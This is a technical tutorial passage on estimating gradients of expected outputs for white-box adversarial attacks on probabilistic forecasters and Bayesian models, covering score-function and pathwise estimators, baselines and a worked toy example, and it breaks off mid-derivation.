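# Estimating the gradient of an expected output when attacking probabilistic models

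## Attacking a model whose answer is a probability distribution

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. The best-known examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier name the wrong object. Such a classifier returns one answer per image, but many other models return a probability distribution over answers. For example, a share-price forecaster may produce thousands of possible price paths for the next ten days, and a Bayesian model averages over the many parameter settings that are plausible given its training data. An attack on such a model aims to change its distribution, which in practice usually means changing an average over it, such as the expected price on day ten.

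The standard attacks use gradient descent, which requires the rate at which the attacked quantity changes with each number in the input. When that quantity is an average over random outputs, there is usually no formula for this rate, and the attacker has to estimate it from samples. The estimate can be noisy or systematically wrong, and either fault weakens the attack. A model that survives a weak attack may look more robust than it is. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break those defences later.

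### Gradient attacks on a single output

The attacks discussed here are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model but not the training data. They are also white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. This assumption favors the attacker, and according to NIST, its main use is to test how well a system withstands a worst-case adversary.

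Write $x$ for the input, a list of numbers, and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the small change that the attacker adds to it. The attacker picks a loss, a function that is small when the model's output on $x+\delta$ is what the attacker wants. Backpropagation is the chain-rule procedure that gives the gradient of a loss with respect to a network's weights during training, and it gives the gradient with respect to the input just as easily. The attacker takes a short step of size $\alpha$ against that gradient,

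$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\nabla_\delta\,\text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta)\big),$$

then recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again.

Nothing in this recipe keeps $\delta$ small. Many attackers therefore set a hard limit $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|$ might be the ordinary Euclidean length or the largest change to any single number. Whenever a step lands outside the limit, the attacker moves $\delta$ back to the nearest allowed point. This move is a projection, and the whole procedure is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it for image classifiers as

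$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ the projection. The plus sign is there because their attacker wants to push the classifier's own loss $L$ up. The fast gradient sign method, an older and cheaper attack, takes a single step of this kind.

The attacker can replace the hard limit with a penalty by adding a weighted $\|\delta\|$ term to the loss. A larger perturbation then lowers the total only if it reduces the original loss by more than it increases the penalty. The attacker adjusts the weight until the perturbation is small enough. The Carlini-Wagner attack on image classifiers works this way.

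There is decent evidence that such simple procedures find about the best perturbation that any gradient-based search would. For each of five images from two standard collections, Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points inside the allowed region. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they attacked classifiers whose gradients can be computed exactly by backpropagation, so the result doesn't show what happens when the gradient is an estimate.

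Researchers at first adapted the image attacks to forecasting with little change. They replaced the image with a time series and the classification loss with squared error, as *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes. That works for a forecaster that returns one number per future date.

### Replacing the output with an expected statistic

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to attack forecasters that output a distribution. Its model takes a sequence $x$ of past values and gives a predictive distribution $q(y \mid x)$ over future sequences $y = (y_1, y_2, \dots)$. A distribution is hard to target directly, so the attacker picks a statistic $\chi$, which maps a sampled future to a number, and tries to change its expected value. In the paper's share-price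 experiments, $\chi$ is sometimes the return after $h$ days, $y_h/x_{-1} - 1$, where $x_{-1}$ is the last known price. It can also be the payoff of an option, or an indicator that equals 1 if the price reaches a set level within $h$ days and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that indicator is the probability that an order to sell at that level goes through.

The attacker also needs a target $t$ for the expected statistic and a distance $\phi$ that measures how far off it is. The problem is then to find the $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ that brings the expected statistic closest to $t$. Since the hard constraint makes for a difficult optimisation, Dang-Nhu and colleagues use the penalty form and minimise

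$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x+\delta)}[\chi(y)],\,t\big).$$

A larger $c$ gives more weight to reaching the target and less to keeping the perturbation small. They run the attack with many values of $c$, from 0.01 to 1,000,000 in the share-price experiments, and keep the best result that stays within $\varepsilon$. In the experiments on household electricity use, the statistic is consumption 18 hours ahead, and the target is 50% above or below the model's prediction from the unaltered input.

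Other papers pose the same problem with small variations. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) let $\chi$ return several numbers, so that an attacker can target several future dates at once. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) pose the problem for Bayesian regression and classification, and use a hard limit and projection instead of Dang-Nhu and colleagues' penalty.

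If $\phi$ is the squared distance, the chain rule gives the gradient of the penalised objective:

$$\nabla_\delta \|\delta\| + 2c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)] - t\big)\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x+\delta)}[\chi(y)].$$

The penalty term has an explicit derivative. The bracket requires only the expected statistic, which the attacker can approximate by averaging over samples. The only difficult part is the last factor, the gradient of an expected value.

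### Why the expected value has no formula

For some probabilistic models, this factor is easy to compute. Suppose a network reads past data and returns the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of a Gaussian distribution for tomorrow's price. The expected price is $\mu(x)$, which is a network output, so backpropagation gives its gradient. The expected payoff of a simple option on tomorrow's price also has a textbook formula in $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

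The model that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attack forecasts several steps ahead. It follows *DeepAR*, a forecaster that Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) developed at Amazon. It is autoregressive, meaning that each new value depends on earlier values, including those the model has just produced. A recurrent network encodes past values in a hidden state $h_1$, a list of numbers. It uses $h_1$ to compute the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and the forecaster draws $y_1$ from that Gaussian. The forecaster then feeds $y_1$ back into the network as if it were an observed price. This gives a new hidden state $h_2 = h(h_1, y_1)$, which determines the Gaussian for the next draw, $y_2$. Repeating these steps to the end of the forecast period produces one possible future, and many such futures together represent the joint forecast.

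The expected value on day two is already an integral:

$$\mathbb{E}[y_2] = \int \mu\big(h(h_1, y_1)\big)\;\mathcal{N}\big(y_1;\,\mu(h_1), \sigma(h_1)^2\big)\,dy_1,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ stands for the Gaussian density. If the network were linear in $y_1$, the integral would reduce to a formula. It is nonlinear, so a Gaussian goes in and some other shape, with no name, comes out. By day ten there are nine earlier values to integrate over. A numerical grid with 20 points for each of them would need $20^9$ evaluations, about half a trillion, for one expected value at one input.

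Although the integral is intractable, the probability density of any particular ten-day path is easy to compute, because it is the product of ten Gaussian densities whose means and standard deviations the network outputs at each step. This also makes the model straightforward to train. The true values are known during training, so the network receives the true $y_1$ when it predicts $y_2$, and backpropagation works on the likelihood without any sampling. The model needs random draws only when it forecasts unknown values, which is when the attacker targets it.

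According to *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained forecasters differ in whether they need sampling to describe a distribution. Chronos generates a future piece by piece from its own samples, much as DeepAR does, and Sundial turns random noise into sampled futures. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex can return quantiles directly, such as the value that the price on day ten has a 90% chance of staying below. These quantiles are deterministic outputs, so an attacker can backpropagate to them as usual. But quantiles for separate days do not determine how prices on those days move together. An attacker interested in the highest price over ten days therefore needs sampled paths, and the expected value of that price again has no formula.

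### A two-step example with a known answer

A toy forecaster keeps the feedback loop and is still simple enough to solve by hand. It has one input number $u$, which the attacker controls, and two steps:

$$y_1 = u + \eta_1, \qquad y_2 = y_1^2 + \eta_2.$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The squaring stands in for the nonlinear network that receives the first draw. The statistic is $\chi(y) = y_2$. Its expected value is

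$$\mathbb{E}[y_2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(u+\eta_1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\eta_2] = u^2 + 2u\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_1] + \mathbb{E}[\eta_1^2] = u^2 + 1.$$

The true gradient with respect to $u$ is therefore $2u$, which is 2 at $u = 1$. Any gradient estimator should give 2 there, at least on average.

For example, an attacker might start at $u = 1$, where the expected output is 2, and want to raise that output to $t = 5$. With squared distance and $c = 1$, the distance term has gradient $2 \times (2-5) \times 2 = -12$, so a step against it increases $u$. The best perturbation is about 0.97, slightly less than the 1 needed to hit the target, because larger perturbations are penalised more. With $c = 0.01$, the penalty outweighs any progress towards the target and the best perturbation is 0, which is why attackers try a range of values for $c$.

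Replacing every draw with its mean removes the randomness but can give the wrong forecast and the wrong gradient. In the example, it gives $y_2 = u^2$, so the forecast at $u = 1$ is 1 when it should be 2. The gradient is still correct, but only because the noise adds a constant to the expected value. If the second step cubed $y_1$, the true expected value would be $u^3 + 3u$, with gradient 6 at $u = 1$, but using the means would give a gradient of 3.

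### Monte Carlo estimates, bias and variance

The usual way around an intractable expected value is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over $L$ random samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x)}[\chi(y)] \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\chi(y^l), \qquad y^l \sim q(y\mid x).$$

The estimate is random, so a second set of samples will give a different number. Its bias is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value. Its variance measures how much it scatters from one repetition to the next. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

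The plain average above is unbiased for any $L$. Its variance is that of a single sample divided by $L$, so the typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$. In the toy forecaster, a single $y_2$ has variance $4u^2 + 3$, which is 7 at $u = 1$. With 50 samples, the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[y_2]$, whose true value is 2, has a standard error of about 0.37. Reducing this to 0.037 takes 5,000 samples.

An attacker also has to consider the bias and variance of gradient estimates, which affect the attack differently. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, explain that optimisation with noisy gradients can still be guaranteed to converge if the gradients are right on average, since errors in different directions cancel over many steps. Variance then mainly slows the attack, because noisier gradients require smaller steps and more of them. Bias does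 not cancel, and increasing the number of samples $L$ reduces only some kinds of it.

In the share-price experiments, Dang-Nhu and colleagues used 50 samples per gradient, 1,000 gradient steps per attack and nine values of $c$, which comes to 450,000 simulated futures for each input and target. An estimator that needs ten times as many samples for the same accuracy is therefore a serious handicap.

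### Why backpropagation stops at a random draw

Whether we can backpropagate through the Monte Carlo average depends on how the program produced its samples. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of every operation between input and output. If one of those operations is "draw a number from a Gaussian with mean $u$", the program receives a number, say 1.8, with no record of how it would have differed had $u$ been slightly larger. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes the path from input to output as blocked by the random variable. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling operation as zero.

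Suppose the toy forecaster draws $y_1$ from a Gaussian with mean $u$, then squares it and adds noise to get $y_2$. Because $u$ affects $y_2$ only through the draw, backpropagation returns a gradient of 0 for every sample, and the average is 0 however many samples are used. This estimate has no variance but a bias of $-2$. An attacker who trusted it would conclude that $u$ has no influence on the forecast.

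A cruder method is to measure the slope between two points. The attacker estimates the expected value at $u = 1$ and again at $u = 1.1$, subtracts the first from the second, and divides by 0.1. On average this gives 2.1, which is slightly biased. But with 50 fresh samples at each point, the standard deviation is about 5.4, because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the sampling noise by ten. Moving the points closer together reduces the bias but increases the noise. The attacker also has to repeat the measurement for every input number, and the share-price model takes 241 past prices.

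### Randomness that the input can and cannot influence

The difficulty does not arise for every random model. What matters is whether the input affects the distribution from which the random numbers come.

In some models it does not. A Bayesian neural network has random weights, whose distribution was settled when training ended. Monte Carlo dropout, which Besher and colleagues describe as a cheap approximation to such a network, switches off a random set of units on each run and treats the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Other models add random noise to the input before they process it. In all of these the model draws some random quantity $w$ from a fixed distribution $p(w)$ and then computes an output $f(x+\delta, w)$. If the statistic takes that output directly, the gradient moves inside the average at once:

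$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{p(w)}\big[\chi(f(x+\delta, w))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(w)}\big[\nabla_\delta\,\chi(f(x+\delta, w))\big].$$

This only requires $\chi$ and $f$ to be reasonably smooth. The attacker draws $L$ values of $w$, backpropagates through the model once for each, and averages the gradients to get an unbiased estimate.

In the autoregressive forecaster the input shapes the distribution itself. The attacker changes the past prices, these change the hidden state, and the hidden state sets the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian that produces $y_1$. Moving the gradient inside the integral now gives

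$$\nabla_\delta \int \chi(y)\,q(y\mid x+\delta)\,dy = \int \chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta\,q(y\mid x+\delta)\,dy.$$

The equation is correct, but its right-hand side is no longer an expectation. A density integrates to 1, so its derivative integrates to 0 and must be negative in some places unless it is zero everywhere. In the toy forecaster, the derivative of the density of $y_1$ with respect to $u$ is negative below $u$ and positive above it. A function with negative values is not a probability density, so we can't draw samples from it to form a Monte Carlo estimate.

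A single model can contain both sorts of randomness. Arce and colleagues write the prediction of a Bayesian model as one average inside another. The outer average is over parameter values, whose distribution depends only on the training data. The inner average is over outcomes $y$ given those parameters and the altered input, so its distribution changes with the input. In simple cases, such as Bayesian linear regression with a conjugate prior (one chosen to keep the algebra tractable), both averages have closed forms and the attacker needs no samples. Otherwise, the attacker has to rewrite the inner average before sampling.

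There are two standard ways to rewrite the integral. The score-function estimator turns it back into an average by differentiating the logarithm of the density. The pathwise estimator writes each draw as a differentiable function of the input and fixed noise, as in the formula $y_1 = u + \eta_1$, so that the randomness no longer depends on the input.

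## Differentiating the probabilities: the score-function estimator

The score-function estimator makes the integral an average again by multiplying and dividing by $q$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x+\delta)}[\chi(y)]
&= \int \chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta\,q(y\mid x+\delta)\,dy\\
&= \int \chi(y)\,q(y\mid x+\delta)\,\frac{\nabla_\delta\,q(y\mid x+\delta)}{q(y\mid x+\delta)}\,dy\\
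&= \int \chi(y)\,q(y\mid x+\delta)\,\nabla_\delta \log q(y\mid x+\delta)\,dy\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x+\delta)}\big[\chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta \log q(y\mid x+\delta)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line uses the log-derivative identity, $\nabla \log q = \nabla q / q$, which is the chain rule applied to a logarithm. The last line is an average over the model's own predictive distribution, so the attacker can estimate it from $L$ sampled outputs:

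$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)] \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\chi(y^l)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y^l\mid x+\delta), \qquad y^l\sim q(y\mid x+\delta).$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\delta \log q$ the score. Each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability of a particular output changes as one number in the input rises. The estimator weights each output's score by the statistic, so it points towards inputs that make outputs with a high statistic more probable.

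In the toy forecaster, $y_1$ comes from a Gaussian with mean $u$ and variance 1, and its score is $y_1 - u = \eta_1$. The second draw adds nothing to the score, because $u$ has no effect on the distribution of $y_2$ once $y_1$ is fixed, so each sample gives the estimate $y_2\,\eta_1$. At $u = 1$, the draws $\eta_1 = 1$ and $\eta_2 = 0$ give $y_2 = 4$ and an estimate of 4. If $\eta_1 = -1$ instead, $y_2$ and the estimate are both 0. These two estimates happen to average to the true gradient, 2. The average over all possible draws is $\mathbb{E}\big[((u+\eta_1)^2+\eta_2)\,\eta_1\big] = 2u$, which is the true gradient for any $u$.

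According to Mohamed and colleagues, several groups derived the estimator independently in the 1960s, one of them for the design of nuclear reactors. *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* (Glynn, 1990) presented it as a tool for optimising simulated systems such as computers with queues of jobs. In 1992 Williams introduced it to reinforcement learning as REINFORCE, where the gradient is with respect to a network's weights, not its input. Developers now use versions of REINFORCE to train language models, and much of the recent work on reducing the estimator's noise comes from that use.

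### When the exchange is valid

Mohamed and colleagues list three conditions for moving the gradient inside the integral:

- The density $q$ is continuously differentiable in its parameters.
- The product $\chi q$ is integrable, and differentiable in those parameters.
- Some integrable function of $y$ bounds the size of $\chi\,\nabla q$ for every value of the parameters.

Most distributions in machine learning are smooth enough to satisfy these conditions. Dang-Nhu and colleagues note that the gradient of their forecaster's density is continuous at every input. The density's standard deviation is the exponential of a network output, so it can't reach zero.

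The exchange can fail when a parameter moves the edge of the range of possible outputs. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution on $[0, \theta]$ with $\chi(y) = y$. The expected value is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $+1/2$. Inside the range, the density is $1/\theta$ and its logarithm is $-\log\theta$, so the score is $-1/\theta$ for every sample. The estimator's average is then

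$$\mathbb{E}\Big[y\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{\theta}\Big)\Big] = -\frac{\theta/2}{\theta} = -\frac{1}{2}.$$

Increasing $\theta$ by a small amount $h$ has two effects. It lowers the density everywhere between 0 and $\theta$, which changes the expected value by $-h/2$. It also makes outputs just above $\theta$ possible, which adds about $h$. The score-function estimator captures only the first effect, because no sample lands above $\theta$. With more samples, the estimate therefore converges to $-1/2$ instead of the true gradient, $1/2$, and an attacker who followed it would move in the wrong direction at every step.

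The score-function estimator works for the autoregressive forecaster because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, whatever the input. It could fail for a forecaster that predicted a price range with hard limits computed from the input.

### Applying the estimator to a forecaster

Since a sampled path's density is a product over time steps, its logarithm is a sum. For Gaussian steps with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$,

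$$\log q(y\mid x+\delta) = \sum_i \Big[-\log\sigma_i - \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

Only $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ vary with the perturbation, so the score is

$$\nabla_\delta\log q = \sum_i\Big[\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\nabla_\delta\mu_i + \Big(\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^3}-\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big)\nabla_\delta\sigma_i\Big].$$

The score-function estimator treats the sampled values $y_i$ as constants, so backpropagation runs from the predicted means and standard deviations through the hidden states to the input, without passing through the sampling step.

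The attacker doesn't have to code the score by hand. Schulman and colleagues give a shortcut called a surrogate loss, an expression whose ordinary gradient equals the estimate. One gradient estimate takes five steps:

1. Run the forecaster on $x+\delta$, sample $L$ paths, and store them as plain numbers.
2. Compute the statistic $\chi(y^l)$ for each path and store that as a plain number too.
3. Feed each stored path back into the network as if it were real data, and compute its log-probability. This is the same calculation as in training.
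4. Multiply each log-probability by its statistic and average the products. This average is the surrogate loss.
5. Backpropagate from the surrogate loss to $\delta$.

A single backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to all the past prices. The value of the surrogate loss has no useful meaning.

The samples must be stored as plain numbers. In the toy forecaster, the log-density of $y_1$ is $-(y_1-u)^2/2$ plus a constant. If the program instead keeps $y_1$ as the formula $u + \eta_1$, the log-density becomes $-\eta_1^2/2$ plus a constant, which does not depend on $u$, so the score is zero for every sample. The statistic must also be stored as a plain number. As *DiCE* (2018) explains, the score-function estimator has no term containing the log-probability times the derivative of the statistic, and fixing the sampled values keeps that term out.

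The one exception is the share-return statistic, which contains the last known price. If the attacker alters that price and measures the return from the altered value, the statistic depends on $\delta$ directly as well as through the forecast. Schulman and colleagues show that the gradient then has a second term, the average of $\nabla_\delta\chi$ with the sampled path fixed.

### What the attacker needs

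The attacker must be able to sample from the model and differentiate the log-probability of each sample with respect to the input. This rules out generators that turn noise into outputs without providing a density. The log-probability is also hard to compute when the attacker conditions the forecast on an observation, such as a known price on day ten.

The statistic can be almost anything, since only its value enters the formula. It may jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, as the indicator for a sell order does, or it may be the profit of a trading program that the attacker can run but whose code is secret. The outputs may also be discrete, such as words or counts.

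### Why the estimates are noisy

This generality comes with high variance, because the estimator doesn't use the slope of the statistic, only how the statistic and the score vary together. At $u = 1$ in the toy forecaster, a single-sample estimate has mean 2 and variance 31 (a standard deviation of about 5.6). About a third of these estimates are negative, although the true gradient is positive.

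Adding a constant to the statistic doesn't change the true gradient but can make the estimate far noisier. Suppose tomorrow's price is Gaussian with mean $\mu = 100$ and standard deviation 1, and the attacker wants the gradient of the expected price with respect to $\mu$. The true gradient is 1. Each sample gives the estimate $y\,(y-\mu)$, which is roughly 100 times a standard normal draw and has a variance of 10,002. Even with 50 samples, the standard error is about 14.

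The estimator is also noisier for longer forecasts. Each time step adds a term to the score that has mean zero given the earlier steps, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, concluded that the estimator's variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the statistic is itself a sum of $D$ terms, Mohamed and colleagues give a variance of order $D^2$.

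Drawing more samples improves the estimate only slowly, so an attacker may want to reuse paths sampled at an earlier perturbation $\delta'$. Weighting each path by the ratio $q(y\mid x+\delta)/q(y\mid x+\delta')$ keeps the estimate unbiased, but reuse is sensible only when the perturbation has barely changed. The ratio is a product with one factor per time step, and Glynn found that its variance generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the change in the perturbation shifts the mean of every Gaussian by half a standard deviation, the ratio has a variance of 0.28 for a one-step forecast, 11 for ten steps and about 400 for 24.

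### Subtracting a baseline

A much cheaper remedy is to subtract a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the statistic:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\chi(y^l)-b\big)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y^l\mid x+\delta).$$

This leaves the mean unchanged because the score averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\delta\log q\big] = b\int q\,\frac{\nabla_\delta\,q}{q}\,dy = b\,\nabla_\delta\int q\,dy = b\,\nabla_\delta 1 = 0.$$

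In the example of tomorrow's price, subtracting a baseline of 100 reduces the variance from 10,002 to 2, and the standard error of a 50-sample estimate from 14 to 0.2.

The proof again requires exchanging the gradient and the integral. In the uniform example, the score is always $-1/\theta$, so its average isn't zero and a baseline $b$ changes the expected estimate to $-1/2 + b/\theta$. Averaging the score over many samples can therefore serve as a simple test. If the average clearly differs from zero, either the exchange is invalid or the code has a bug.

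For the toy forecaster at $u = 1$, the variance per sample is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_2-b)^2\,\eta_1^2\big] - 2^2 = 15 + (b-4)^2.$$

| Baseline | Variance per sample | Standard error with 50 samples | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0.79 | 3,100 |
| 2, the expected statistic | 19 | 0.62 | 1,900 |
| 4, the optimal baseline | 15 | 0.55 | 1,500 |

A poorly chosen baseline can increase the variance. In this example, any baseline between 0 and 8 reduces it, but a baseline of 10 raises it to 51.

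It may seem odd that the best baseline is 4 when the expected statistic is 2. The general formula, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, credit to Greensmith and colleagues, is

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\chi(y)\,\|\nabla_\delta\log q\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\delta\log q\|^2\big]}.$$

This is a weighted average of the statistic that gives more weight to samples with large scores, because they contribute most of the noise. In the toy forecaster, a large $\eta_1$ of either sign tends to go with a large $y_2$, so the weighted average is higher than the plain one. The two averages are equal only when the statistic is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score.

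Researchers differ on how much worse the plain mean is than the optimal baseline. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, constructed cases in which the optimal baseline is arbitrarily better, but found that a baseline equal to the expected outcome usually reduces variance about as well. Han and Hu suspect that the mean may be far from optimal in language-model training, where longer responses have larger scores and also tend to earn different rewards. For most attacks the mean is probably good enough. It takes almost no extra computation, and in the toy forecaster it achieves three-quarters of the possible variance reduction. Computing $b^\star$ requires the size of each sample's individual score, so one backward pass for the whole average is no longer enough.

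Dang-Nhu and colleagues give their score-function formula without a baseline. The omission should matter little for share returns, which are close to zero, but it could matter a good deal for electricity consumption, which is well above zero.

### Estimating the baseline from the same samples

The attacker doesn't know the expected statistic and has to estimate it. A running average over earlier gradient steps is easy to maintain, but it lags behind, since the attack is deliberately moving the expected statistic. The leave-one-out baseline uses only the current samples. For each sample, it is the average statistic of the others:

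$$b_l = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j\neq l}\chi(y^j).$$

In experiments on fine-tuning language models, *Back to Basics* (2024) found this much more effective than a moving average.

Leaving out the sample's own statistic keeps the baseline independent of the score it multiplies, which the proof of unbiasedness requires. Subtracting the average of all $L$ statistics breaks this independence and multiplies the leave-one-out estimate by exactly $(L-1)/L$. With 50 samples, the expected gradient in the toy forecaster would be 1.96 instead of 2. For an attacker, this has the same effect as reducing the weight $c$ by 2%. Dividing the sum by $L-1$ instead of $L$ removes this bias, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends this form as slightly easier to program.

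Estimating the baseline adds little noise. For the toy forecaster with 50 samples, Han and Hu's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.620, compared with 0.616 if the attacker knew the expected statistic exactly. The optimal baseline is harder to estimate safely, because putting the same samples into the formula for $b^\star$ introduces a bias. Mohamed and colleagues say such biases are often small and shrink quickly as the number of samples grows.

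### Dropping terms that cannot matter

If the statistic depends only on the first $h$ steps of the forecast, the score terms for later steps add only noise. Given the first $h$ values, the statistic is constant and each later score term averages zero, so the product of the two also averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline does. Glynn was already using this argument in 1987.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent Gaussian draws with mean $u$ and variance 1, and the statistic is the first draw. With a baseline of $u$, the full estimator has a variance of 11 per sample. Dropping the nine later terms reduces it to 2. In the electricity experiments, the model forecasts 24 hours but the attack targets hour 18, so an attacker can stop sampling each path at that hour. An attacker can't drop any terms when the target is the price on the last day, because every earlier draw may affect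 that price.

Many statistics are sums over time, such as total consumption over a day. Write such a statistic as $\chi = \sum_j \chi_j$, where $\chi_j$ depends only on values up to step $j$. Schulman and colleagues' general rule is to multiply each score term only by the parts of the statistic that its draw can influence:

$$\sum_i \nabla_\delta\log q(y_i\mid y_{<i},\,x+\delta)\,\sum_{j\ge i}\chi_j.$$

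Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the values sampled before step $i$. The baseline can also differ from step to step and may depend on anything that the draw at that step does not influence. *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) uses a leave-one-out baseline for each time step, so that a good or bad result late in a sequence does not affect every term equally. To train physical systems, *Physical policy gradient theorem for in situ stochastic-adjoint training* (2026) sorts simulated trajectories into 20 groups by their state just before each random draw and computes the leave-one-out average within each group. Someone attacking a share-price model could similarly group paths by the previous day's price, although 50 paths would leave only a few in each group.

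None of these remedies uses the slope of the statistic, even when the attacker could easily compute it. In the toy forecaster, the score-function estimator still has a variance of 15 per sample with the best constant baseline, compared with 4 for the pathwise estimator, which uses the slope.

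## Differentiating the samples: the pathwise estimator

The pathwise estimator fixes the random numbers behind each sample and differentiates the sample itself. To draw from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a program can draw $\eta$ from the standard normal distribution and return $\mu + \sigma\eta$. For a fixed $\eta$, the sample is a deterministic function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, with derivatives 1 and $\eta$.

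More generally, suppose the attacker can write each sampled output as $y = g(\delta, \eta)$, where $g$ is differentiable in $\delta$ and the distribution $p(\eta)$ of the noise does not depend on $\delta$. Averaging over outputs is then the same as averaging over noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x+\delta)}[\chi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\eta)}\big[\chi(g(\delta,\eta))\big].$$

The perturbation no longer affects the distribution on the right, so the gradient moves inside the average, and the chain rule does the rest:

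$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x+\delta)}[\chi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\eta)}\big[\nabla_\delta\,\chi(g(\delta,\eta))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\eta)}\left[\frac{\partial \chi}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta}\right].$$

The attacker draws $L$ values of $\eta$ and averages the expression in the last bracket.

In the toy forecaster, $y_2 = (u+\eta_1)^2 + \eta_2$, so each sample gives the gradient estimate $2(u+\eta_1) = 2y_1$. Its mean is $2u$, the true gradient, and its variance is 4 for any $u$. At $u = 1$, the plain score-function estimator has a variance of 31. With 50 samples, the standard error is 0.28 for the pathwise estimator and 0.79 for the score-function estimator.

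The pathwise estimator can be derived from the crude method of measuring the slope between $u = 1$ and $u = 1.1$. With 50 fresh samples at each point, the slope estimate has a standard deviation of 5.4. If the attacker reuses the same noise at both points, $\eta_2$ cancels and each sample gives a slope of $2.1 + 2\eta_1$, so the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 0.28. As the two points move closer together, the bias shrinks to zero without the noise increasing, and the limit is the pathwise estimator.

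According to Mohamed and colleagues, Ho and Cao developed the estimator in 1983 under the name infinitesimal perturbation analysis. In machine learning it is better known as the reparametrization trick.

### How a change in one past price reaches the forecast

For their Gaussian forecaster, Dang-Nhu and colleagues write each sampled value as

$$y_i = \mu(h_i) + \eta_i\,\sigma(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state and $\eta_i$ is a standard normal draw. Suppose the attacker slightly raises one past price and keeps every $\eta_i$ the same. The network reads the new price, which changes $h_1$ and therefore the mean and standard deviation for the first day. If the mean rises by 0.5 cents and the standard deviation by 0.1 cents, $y_1$ rises by 0.7 cents on a path with $\eta_1 = 2$ and by 0.3 cents on a path with $\eta_1 = -2$.

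The next hidden state, $h_2 = h(h_1, y_1)$, changes both because $h_1$ has changed and because the network receives a different $y_1$. This changes $y_2$, and so on to the end of the forecast:

$$\frac{dy_i}{d\delta} = \left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial h_i} + \eta_i\,\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial h_i}\right)\frac{dh_i}{d\delta}, \qquad \frac{dh_{i+1}}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\delta} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{dy_i}{d\delta}.$$

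Putting the first equation into the second gives $dh_{i+1}/d\delta = J_i\,dh_i/d\delta$, where

$$J_i = \frac{\partial h}{\partial h_i} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial y_i}\left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial h_i} + \eta_i\,\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial h_i}\right).$$

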